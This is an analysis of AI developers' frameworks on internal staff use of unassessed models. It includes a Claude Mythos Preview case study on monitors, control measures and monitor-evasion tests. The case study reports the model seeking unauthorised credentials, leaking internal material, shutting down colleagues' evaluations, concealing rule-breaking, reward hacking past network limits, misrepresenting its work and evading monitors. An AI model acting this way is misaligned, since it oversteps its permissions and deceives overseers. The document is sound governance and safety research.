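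OpenAI has to run its automated evaluations on an agent that meets this description before deploying it, so it can't start using the agent across the company and test it later.

The framework applies to agent deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks aren't covered by an existing Safeguards Report. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's written account of the protections for a deployment and how well they work. "Plausible" is a low bar, and it sensibly doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether an agent will reach the threshold. But if OpenAI has already written a report on a dangerous ability in an earlier agent, a new agent with the same ability might not need a new risk determination, even if it is better at other things.

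Three hypothetical cases show when OpenAI's framework lets staff use a new model before OpenAI tests it. In the first, OpenAI plans to release the model in June, and engineers start asking it for code in April. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally and requires testing "prior to deployment". That most naturally means before the June release, so the engineers can use the model in April. In the second, OpenAI connects the model to its computing cluster as an agent that plans and runs experiments overnight, far better than any earlier agent. OpenAI should test that agent before anyone uses it. In the third, the agent is only slightly better than the current one. That isn't a substantial increase in the frontier, so staff can probably use it immediately.

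The April case is the most common and the least clear. OpenAI neither explicitly allows nor forbids engineers to use a model before the evaluations. The same weights can move from the first case to the second when somebody gives the model tools and a long-running task. The framework then calls for an evaluation, but someone at OpenAI has to notice that the engineers' assistant has become a significant agent. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

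The safeguards OpenAI requires also depend on the danger. The framework tracks three categories of capability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. At High, the guidelines are uneven in the safeguards they set out for models used only by staff.

| Category | For external deployment at High | For internal use at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse | Security controls |
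| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse | Security controls; for large-scale internal deployment, safeguards against a misaligned model |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls |

Only the cybersecurity guidelines mention large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI explains that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that limit its other risks. That danger also exists inside the company.

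The entry for AI self-improvement is more surprising because at the High level the guidelines call only for security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so the threshold is about internal use almost by definition. OpenAI presents High as an early milestone by which it should have made progress on larger investments in safety. That may justify modest requirements, but those requirements leave researchers free to use the model widely while the investments are still under way.

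A more general rule partly fills these gaps. Any covered system that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. For a significant internal agent, that should mean having the safeguards in place before staff use it, whatever the risk category. The Safety Advisory Group recommends how the general rule and the guidelines should fit together, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The sections on testing and safeguards describe no separate procedure for granting early access.

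At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development". The section explaining this is titled "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but its text mentions only development. A company could stop training a model and still let engineers use the last checkpoint. The title strongly suggests that OpenAI didn't intend to allow this, and it would be hard to defend as safe treatment of a model that calls for "extreme caution". Still, the instruction to halt doesn't explicitly bar staff from using the model.

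OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document on its legal obligations, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". OpenAI doesn't list the internal cases, but the concern in them is a model that gets around the company's oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)", and OpenAI may deploy it.

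Under that sentence, internal use needs approval, which Anthropic's version 3.4 doesn't clearly require. The sentence also lists internal use separately from deployment, so "deploy" here seems to mean external release. The word "continued" may apply to internal use as well as development, in which case staff would already have the model when the approval comes. If the risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further protections, but doesn't say that staff must stop using it.

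### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind treats large-scale internal use as a possible danger in itself. It already reviewed a safety case, a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks to a manageable level, before externally launching models that had reached certain capability levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, announced in September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its advanced capability levels for machine learning research and development. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

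METR found three sets of capability levels in version 3.0, for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The September 2025 announcement tied the internal reviews to the research levels alone. On that description, all staff could use a model that had reached only a misuse level without a review, and a small team could do the same with a model at an advanced research level. Google DeepMind's choice fits how staff would use such a model, since AI research is the company's business. But the review applies only after a model has reached the level, so a model still under assessment could be in wide use before anyone knew that it needed a safety case.

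Other developers have similar rules about what to do after an assessment. According to METR's quotation of its policy, Meta will stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and the company can't reduce the danger. Amazon will apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. METR compared nine elements of twelve developers' policies. Internal use isn't one of them, but the comparison shows that Naver, Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment plans and none for halting development. If they understand deployment as public release, those conditions don't apply while only staff are using a model. All twelve policies include deployment mitigations, but METR describes these as measures against unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities, and an engineer whose employer has given them access is an authorised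 user.

### Rules that wait for a finding

Many of these rules require a safeguard or review once a model has reached some threshold, but the company finds out whether it has by completing the assessment. Until then, the rule has no effect, even if the model has reached the threshold and staff are already using it.

How serious this is depends on the wording. A developer could write what looks like the same rule in three ways:

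- Safeguards apply if the model has reached the threshold.
- Safeguards apply once the company determines that the model has reached the threshold.
- Safeguards apply until the company determines that the model has not reached the threshold.

Suppose that checkpoint A in the invented calendar already had a dangerous ability when engineers got it on 13 March, and that the company established this on 15 April. If the rule requires safeguards whenever a model has such an ability, the company broke it for 33 days without knowing. If the rule requires safeguards only once the company has found the model dangerous, they became due on 15 April and the company didn't break the rule. If the rule requires safeguards until the company has found the model safe, they were due on 13 March, and everyone could have known that at the time.

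Anthropic's 30-day rule and Amazon's promise to act on what evaluations demonstrate both depend on a finding of danger. In Anthropic's version 2.2, the condition for deploying a model refers to what the model can do. If the company fails to prove that a model is safe, version 2.2 also treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This is close to waiting for a finding of safety, although the company makes that judgment after the tests. OpenAI's rule for significant internal agents comes closest to the cautious wording because it requires the evaluations first.

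If new duties begin only when a model is found dangerous, a company also has a mild incentive to assess it slowly, even if everyone acts in good faith. An assessment team that is unsure about its results will reasonably want another week of tests, and during that week staff keep the model and the company takes on no new duties. If staff had to wait for a finding of safety, engineers would press the team to finish. That pressure could lead to rushed tests that miss things, but it would at least make the delay visible to people who want it to end.

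Some thresholds make the problem worse because they include conditions that a company can observe only by letting staff use the model. One of OpenAI's indicators for Critical self-improvement is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months, which nobody can observe until staff have had the model that long. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, which testers could look for earlier. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is either a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that the company observes or expects and that automation could plausibly explain. Testers might be able to check for the first before staff use the model, but the second requires either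 a forecast or a record of what happened when the company's researchers used it.

A defender of the current frameworks could reply that companies already have some evidence about a new model's risks before they finish assessing it. They have the risk determination for the previous model, early benchmark scores for the new one, and some idea of how much the training has changed. That may be enough when the new model is a small step from a well-tested predecessor, and full safeguards for every checkpoint would then be wasteful. The reply is weakest when the new model is much more capable than its predecessor, because the old determination is then least informative and staff have the most reason to want to use the new model immediately.

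A developer can avoid this circularity by making a precautionary designation or by tying its rules to forecasts. OpenAI uses forecasts for its Critical threshold, where additional safeguards apply to models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the threshold. This approach is only as reliable as the forecasts. OpenAI also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but forecasts can't help with these because somebody has to test or use the update before discovering that it is unexpectedly capable.

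It seems more promising to tie the rules to facts the company knows on the first day, such as how many people will use the model, what permissions it will have, and whether it will work without supervision. The frameworks already do this in part. Anthropic's refers to large-scale autonomous research, but the company responds by writing a report. OpenAI's cybersecurity guidelines and Google DeepMind's safety reviews refer to large-scale internal deployment, but apply only once a model has reached the relevant level. A developer could avoid this circularity by requiring a review before any large-scale internal deployment, whatever the model's measured abilities, because it always knows in advance the scale of its own use. It would still have to define "large-scale".

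### The wording compared

In the table, "prohibition" means the developer must complete a test or review before staff get the model. "Permission" includes implied permission, and "silence" means the clauses on testing and deployment leave the case open.

| Framework | Does "deployment" include staff use? | What requires a determination or review? | Must it come before staff access? | Who decides? |
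|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Yes, the deployment standards name employees | A model notably more capable than the last one with a comprehensive assessment | Prohibition on a strict reading, though never stated outright | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes, it refers to "internally deployed" models | A risk report every three to six months; an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model's misalignment or research risks are significantly greater | Implied permission | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions; the chief executive and the officer approve risk reports |
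| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Yes for significant agents, unclear for other models | Planned external release, or a significant internal agent that substantially advances the frontier | Prohibition for those agents; silence on other staff use | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | It lists internal use separately from deployment | External deployment, and some internal cases that involve evading oversight | Permission once the risk is acceptable; silence on use before then | Safety Advisory Group advises; the clause on internal use names no approver |
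| Google DeepMind, as announced for version 3.0 (September 2025) | Large-scale internal deployment counts for some reviews | A model that has reached an advanced machine learning research level | Prohibition for large-scale use at those levels; silence on smaller or earlier use | The announcement names no approver |

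## What safeguards apply while the determination is pending?

Staff can often use a model before anyone has decided how dangerous it is, so the safeguards the company applies in the meantime matter a lot. Which of its promises apply depends on whether the company is still waiting for test results, knows that the model has reached a threshold but doesn't have the safeguards ready, or has finished testing and still can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold.

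Companies have promised less about unfinished assessments than about unready safeguards or inconclusive results, even though staff first get a new model while its assessment is unfinished. In the earlier hypothetical calendar, the assessment is unfinished until 15 April. Suppose the company then decides that checkpoint C has crossed its biology threshold, but engineers need another month to build the misuse filters. The assessment is now finished, but the safeguards aren't ready. If the experts instead can't establish whether C has crossed the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

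| Clause | Situation | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, on timing | Unfinished assessment | Ideally, to finish the tests and the decision within about a month |
| OpenAI, on early safeguard work | Unfinished assessment, but the model looks likely to cross a threshold | To start work on safeguards |
| OpenAI, on Critical models | The model has reached the threshold, or forecasts suggest it will | Additional safeguards during development |
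| Anthropic, version 2.2, on failing to show that a model is safe | Inconclusive result | To act as though the model has crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI, on sandbagging | Scores that may understate the model's ability | To use better tests, or assume a cautious upper estimate |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, on interim risk | Unready safeguards | Temporary measures that give the same assurance, or tighter restrictions |

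OpenAI's clause on early safeguard work is the only one in the table that explicitly mentions a pending determination. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". Starting early shortens any later wait for safeguards, but engineers could use the model throughout that work, before the safeguards are in place.

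OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also delay the determination, for good reasons, by asking for a deep dive. The clause that allows this doesn't require any safeguards during the delay.

### Anthropic's promise about interim risk

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it determined that a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards but couldn't implement them immediately. The promise did not apply while a model was still being assessed. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its numbered sets of protections. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups.

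The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, including blocking some responses, using a less capable model for a particular subject, making automated monitoring more sensitive, and keeping the weights on an isolated network. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

If temporary measures couldn't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train an equally capable or stronger model until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. Anthropic expected to need to withdraw a model or delete weights only rarely, since temporary measures were available.

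These are strong commitments, and some of the temporary measures would work just as well before an assessment is finished. For example, a company could let engineers use a new model for code and send their biology questions to an older model. Most engineers would hardly notice, and the company could do this before it had assessed the new model's biology capabilities.

The clause could also take effect after an inconclusive result, because Anthropic then had to treat the model as needing ASL-3 and reduce the risk until ASL-3 was ready. Neither duty applied while an assessment was merely unfinished. Since version 3.0, the standards have been only recommendations, so a promise to cover the gap until a required standard is ready would have much less to apply to.

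### How Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a precautionary designation for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it had started preparing before it assessed that model.

The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or past the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and expected to need practice running them.

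Anthropic could do much of this work without the new model. For example, it tested its new misuse filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by offering outside testers rewards for getting past them.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests. Some outside experts who probed it told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it did rule out a need for the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) and continued testing after the launch. It might remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

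Anthropic observes that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds. Without precautionary designations, stronger safeguards would therefore tend to be delayed longest for the models that most need them.

The ASL-3 protections are the same whether a model has crossed the capability threshold or Anthropic hasn't ruled out that it has. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers both cases. When Anthropic designates a model ASL-3 as a precaution, it makes no claim about what the model can do, so it can reverse the designation without admitting a mistake.

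### Did the ASL-3 protections bind employees?

ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse and another against theft, and only the measures against theft clearly applied to Anthropic's own staff.

The main measure against misuse was a set of classifiers, models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic has some evidence that these are a serious obstacle. In a public challenge with an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic deployed a different version, so the result may not carry over exactly.

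Anthropic designed this defence mainly against outsiders. The company considers seven ways someone might get lasting help with a weapon, such as finding or buying a way to defeat the classifiers, abusing a trusted customer's exemption, or stealing the weights. None of the seven is an employee misusing the access that comes with the job.

Anthropic's policy also let it give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards if other controls offered equivalent assurance. These controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response plans. The lighter rules for internal use relied on the same kind of controls. Anthropic could therefore have let an employee use Claude Opus 4 without the classifiers and still met the standard, if those controls were good enough.

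The security measures did apply to employees. To access the weights, Anthropic staff had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Measures like these protect a model whether or not the company has released it, and Anthropic was already using two-person approval before it activated ASL-3.

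But an engineer who asks the model for code through an internal tool doesn't need access to the weights, so the approval rule hardly affects everyday use. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it had to withstand. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new category covered anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor. The approval rule still applied to these people, but the company no longer had to show that its defences would stop them.

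The designation also probably did not protect anyone during the weeks before launch. In its announcement, Anthropic writes that it must apply a higher standard if a model has reached a threshold, "or if we have not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one. Read literally, this covers models whose assessments are unfinished, so Claude Opus 4 should have been under ASL-3 from its first usable checkpoint.

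Anthropic probably didn't mean that. In the same announcement, it says its policy "allows" early use of ASL-3, and the policy imposes the duty only after the comprehensive tests have failed to show that the model is safe. Anthropic also says it activated the standard as part of the launch. Still, the literal version would have been a good rule for staff use, because Anthropic had already decided to give this model the protections and could have applied each one internally as it became ready.

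### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI made similar precautionary designations at two launches. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, the two designations had different consequences for employees.

For ChatGPT agent, the biology guidelines required misuse safeguards only for external deployment. The security controls do apply to staff, because they limit access by job, require multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and record who has had access. OpenAI's framework calls for these controls during the development of a High model, so they apply whether or not the model is released.

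OpenAI also lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible response for any model that reaches High in any category, in its section on models that can act for long periods without direction. For ChatGPT agent, such a report would have covered whether the agent might cause severe harm on its own, which also matters when only employees use it, but it wouldn't have restricted what those employees could do with the agent.

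The designation required more for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the cybersecurity guidelines require safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment. The framework's requirements don't show what OpenAI's staff could do with either system before launch.

The duty to have internal safeguards begins when the company treats a model as High, so the timing of that decision matters as much as its content. Suppose employees start using a coding model in early January, and the company first treats it as High at launch in early February. The duty then begins after a month of use. If the company instead designates the model as High when it gets the first strong test scores, the duty could begin within days. In August 2026 OpenAI was again unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold, this time the Critical level in cybersecurity for its upcoming model Astra.

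Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was also a response to the difficulty of ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. Under version 2.2, a model above that threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. The report provided much of that case in advance. It was more relevant to staff use than a biology filter, because Anthropic's own codebase is an obvious place for a model to commit sabotage.

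### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

Public policies leave out much of what companies do internally, so a survey is useful here. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, sends companies a questionnaire for its safety rankings. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes three questions on "broad internal deployment". The first asks whether external safety tests came before or after such deployment, the second what level of safety testing the company requires for it, and the third which safeguards. For the third, companies could choose from this list:

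- filters or other protections against misuse that operate while the model is running
- limits on helpful-only models, with temporary access for staff who have a legitimate research need
- logs of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity
- live monitoring that automatically edits or replaces suspicious outputs

Three companies gave these answers in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

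| Company | Testing it requires | Safeguards it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Formal risk management for some risks, less strict than for external release | All five |
| xAI | No formal requirements | Logs kept for at least 30 days |
| OpenAI | Additional safeguards for models that reach, or are forecast to reach, Critical | Referred to its answer on testing |

These are the companies' own accounts, and an answer could describe a rule that staff don't always follow.

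Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) took part in a second round in November. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the five companies' participation as a win for transparency. The answers still leave a lot unclear, partly because not every company answered every question.

In the Future of Life Institute's results, OpenAI repeated its July answers on testing and safeguards. Another company said it had misuse protections and limits on helpful-only models, and a third said it had the same limits and 30-day logs. One company described its approach as "nuanced" and "rigorous", with each safeguard depending on factors such as the product and the type of harm. That may well be true, but it doesn't specify which safeguards apply to an engineer with a new checkpoint.

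In November, no respondent claimed to analyze all internal interactions or to have live monitoring. Zhipu had claimed both in July, so it either withdrew the claims or just didn't repeat them. That change within four months is a good reason not to rely heavily on a ticked box as evidence of a safeguard.

OpenAI's answer is incomplete even as a description of its own framework, because it mentions only Critical models. The framework also requires safeguards for large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity. The omission may have made little practical difference in November, since OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-5.3-Codex designation until the following February.

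The question about external tests is the most relevant to the interim period. In November, one company had finished these tests before broad internal deployment and one had finished them afterwards. A third had finished only the tests on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming and cyberattacks before deployment. None of the questions covered whether the company's own determination was finished, or which safeguards applied before internal use became "broad".

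These answers may also be out of date. In July 2026 the institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### What each safeguard can do before the results are in

A safeguard is most useful during the interim period if it works without anyone knowing what the model can do. OpenAI's framework lists several arguments that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, including that the model can't act autonomously and that it reliably applies human values. A company can't make either argument with much confidence until it has tested the model, but it can decide on the first day who gets access and which systems the model can reach.

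Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model and makes every other safeguard easier to run. If 300 engineers each send 100 requests a day and an automated monitor flags 1% of them, someone has to read 300 alerts a day. With 20 engineers there are only 20 alerts, which a small team can read properly. However, the company learns less about ordinary use, and choosing trustworthy people does not stop an agent from taking a harmful action that nobody asked for.

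Logging lets a company review earlier use once it understands the model better, though it doesn't prevent anything. If testers discover in April that a checkpoint is unexpectedly good at hacking, investigators can search the March logs for signs that it used that ability. This only works if the logs still exist. In the invented calendar, staff got access on 13 March and the determination came on 15 April. If the company deleted logs after 30 days, it would have lost the first three days of use by then. After six weeks of internal use, it would have lost the first 12 days. It would be better to keep all logs until some time after the determination, however long the determination takes.

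The model must also be unable to tamper with the logs. OpenAI suggests recording agents' actions in a database that can't be edited, which matters if the agents have an employee's permissions. The company should start logging on the first day of use. The institute's questionnaire offered companies another option, a written plan to start logging once models reach a specified capability threshold. No company chose it, and it would be of little use for an unassessed model because the model's early use would not be logged.

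Monitoring can stop harm as well as record it, but someone must first decide what to look for. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. That was sensible for the risk Anthropic had identified, but such a filter wouldn't catch an unexpected dangerous skill in another field. Speed also matters. Anthropic notes that monitors that review conversations afterwards can be more accurate than live ones, but can't intervene right away. That may be enough when a novice would need weeks of help to build a weapon, but an agent working in a company's codebase might finish something harmful in minutes.

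A monitor that works well on the last model may miss what a stronger model does. OpenAI suggests testing how much harmful behavior monitors detect in an agent that red-teamers have trained to behave badly. The results might not hold for a new model more capable than the test agent.

Restricting permissions is the safeguard that depends least on knowing what the model can do. An agent without internet access can't send data to an outside server, whatever its motives, as long as the restriction holds. A company could let a new checkpoint read code and suggest changes, but require a person to approve each change before it takes effect. Of Delaney and colleagues' three grounds for arguing that internal use is safe (means, motive and opportunity), opportunity is the one the company can control directly while the tests are unfinished.

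The exception is cybersecurity, because a model that is good enough at hacking might get around the restrictions. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this with "canary evaluations", in which testers check whether the model can get past simpler, weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it can, they have a warning before the real controls are in danger. A company could run a test like this before giving an agent any real permissions, perhaps as part of a short review like the 24-hour one that Anthropic later held for Claude Mythos Preview.

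Restrictions make the model less useful, and the most valuable work often needs the widest permissions. An engineer who wants an agent to run experiments overnight gains little from one that stops for approval every few minutes. The company could start with read-only access and add permissions as results come in. Staff would get some benefit immediately, and the company would have the most evidence before it allowed the riskiest uses.

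## How did Anthropic decide to let staff use Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of how the model might behave inside the company's own systems. It published its conclusions about the model's risks 42 days later, on 7 April. The details come from two Anthropic documents. The *System Card* (2026) is the report of test results and decisions that the company publishes with a major model, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the danger that the model might act against the company's wishes. Outsiders can't check most of what Anthropic reports, but the company admits mistakes it could have kept to itself.

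Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than most new models. It could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely because of this, Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave the model to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to hold the model back.

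| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just before 24 February | Anthropic sees very strong results in training and tests the model for 24 hours |
| 24 February | Staff get access; version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect; Anthropic publishes its first risk report |
| Late February to early April | Staff use the model heavily; some outside partners get it; Anthropic changes the training after a series of incidents |
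| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and the Alignment Risk Update, and announces the limited release |

### A day of tests before agents got the model

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as it looked ready in capability and safety tests during training. The checkpoint could go straight into agentic coding tools, including some that let a model take many actions without asking a person first. Mythos Preview was improving so much in training that Anthropic worried a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its own systems.

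So for 24 hours it kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and gave the model only to a small testing group. Staff from three teams ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. The teams were alignment (which studies whether models do what their developers intend), interpretability (which studies what happens inside a model as it works) and security. Anthropic names eight of the assessments:

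- an enlarged automated audit, in which another model puts the new one in invented situations and looks for bad behavior
- a version of the audit that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
- tests of skills that would help it get around safeguards
- checks for sandbagging on the dangerous-capability tests
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing any reasoning down
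- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, with monitors watching what the new model did
- a look through its recent behavior in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or cryptographic keys

The teams put their findings into a single recommendation. Anthropic's research leadership reviewed it and then lifted the block on agentic use.

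The review was much narrower than a capability determination. The testers mainly wanted to know whether the model would act against the company, and they had no time to test whether it could help someone make a weapon. That order made sense for a model that was about to start working on Anthropic's own code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. It does seem to be a change in practice, since Anthropic had never before held a model back from its own staff for a review like this.

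### What the review found

The testers found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's, and they recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, its system prompt contained malicious instructions, and it told the user about them instead of carrying them out.

Less reassuringly, the model was clearly better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do substantially more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more plausible that it could plan something harmful without the plan showing in its visible reasoning. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming steps it hadn't done or submitting mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. Testers could still detect this in the transcripts, but the model's competence made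 it harder to spot.

The model's refusal to steal keys is reassuring only if the testers would also have caught subtler misbehavior, and two of the findings were that such misbehavior had become easier to hide. The testers still judged the model safe enough for agentic use, and they may well have been right, given how rarely it did anything bad. But the review gave the company reasons to watch this model more closely than the last one once staff had it.

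### What staff use revealed

Over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Early versions of the model looked for passwords and other credentials they hadn't been given, and sometimes obtained them. One posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another to stop a single evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In very rare cases an early version seemed to recognise that it was breaking a rule and tried to hide what it had done.

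Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was recklessly trying to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden aim. The company describes the risk as "ultimately manageable", but acknowledges that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff, and that a surprise like this "sets a concerning precedent".

During training, the model had sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it skip the work, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes. Anthropic found such signs worrying but couldn't tell whether the model would do anything similar in real use.

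In a later retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour review hadn't tested the model hard enough in the long working sessions that most worried the company. It gives several reasons. The automated auditor struggles to imitate very long sessions convincingly. Because only a small group had access, the model also wasn't exposed to the variety of work it would meet later. Finally, the testers had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

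The worst behavior was also rare, which makes it hard for any short review to catch. If a behavior appears in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions per model. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Claude Mythos Preview's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If we treat those limits as rough rates per session, the standard audit would have a 21% chance of finding at least one attempt to get around restrictions and a 0.2% chance of finding at least one cover-up. To have a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 sessions for attempts to get around restrictions and 3 million for cover-ups.

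The real odds differ because an auditor tries to provoke bad behavior and ordinary users don't. Still, extending the review from a day to a week would probably not have found the rarest problems, though it might have found the more common ones by giving testers time to build longer and more realistic sessions.

Anthropic found a similar limit when it tested the audit itself. It trained a model to put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, but Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use and its monitoring of training data both caught it.

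For future models, Anthropic wants to rehearse the tests on an even earlier checkpoint so that technical problems don't use up the day. It is also building more tests that run inside the software its agents actually use. It considers the review worthwhile and promises to repeat it, but its list of improvements doesn't include a longer one.

### Monitoring during the six weeks

Once agents were using the model, Anthropic relied heavily on monitors that read transcripts afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, read a large share of the internal traffic. A second stage filtered out most false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week.

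Staff first used the model under weaker monitoring, which improved over the following weeks. One of the main monitors initially gave its verdict without reasoning first, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that did reason. Anthropic compared the two on 69 recordings in which Mythos Preview had succeeded at a hidden task. The early monitor caught 70% of them and the later one caught 93%.

A staff member from METR also spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring. Of ten medium-effort attack strategies, the early monitor largely stopped five and the later one seven and a half. That comparison overstates the later monitor's advantage, because the attacker had mostly practised on the early one. The best human-designed attack got past both almost every time, although Anthropic thinks the model was unlikely to find such an attack unless somebody described it.

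The monitors revealed some dishonest behavior that nobody had noticed and several of the most serious incidents, but they let through two others in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the second didn't pass them on to a researcher, probably because it was looking for signs of more dangerous plans.

Late in its evaluations, Anthropic also discovered mistakes that could have led it to trust the written reasoning in the model's transcripts too much. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error let the code that awards the score see that reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good to whatever scores it. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview.

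The strongest argument for letting staff use the model early is that Anthropic responded to the incidents by adding training tasks that penalized it for giving itself extra permissions, taking destructive shortcuts and doing much more than the user had asked. All the most severe incidents came from versions that predated some of the most effective training changes. The tests hadn't revealed the worst behavior, so without staff use the partners might have received a more reckless model.

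That argument doesn't require giving the model all the permissions it had. Anthropic did withhold one, the power to manage access controls. But a developer can learn that an agent will overstep without letting it publish files on the open internet or stop a colleague's jobs, because an attempt that the system blocks and records is nearly as informative as one that succeeds. Anthropic later added technical barriers against unauthorised data transfers, and it could have had them in place on 24 February.

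### When did Anthropic determine the model's risks?

Anthropic's summary of its capability determinations doesn't give their dates, but the evidence behind them narrows the possibilities.

| Risk | Conclusion published on 7 April | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way; strong safeguards apply | Expert testing and trials on an earlier, helpful-only version, plus automated tests |
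| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Below the threshold | The same kinds of tests; no trial participant produced a plan without critical flaws |
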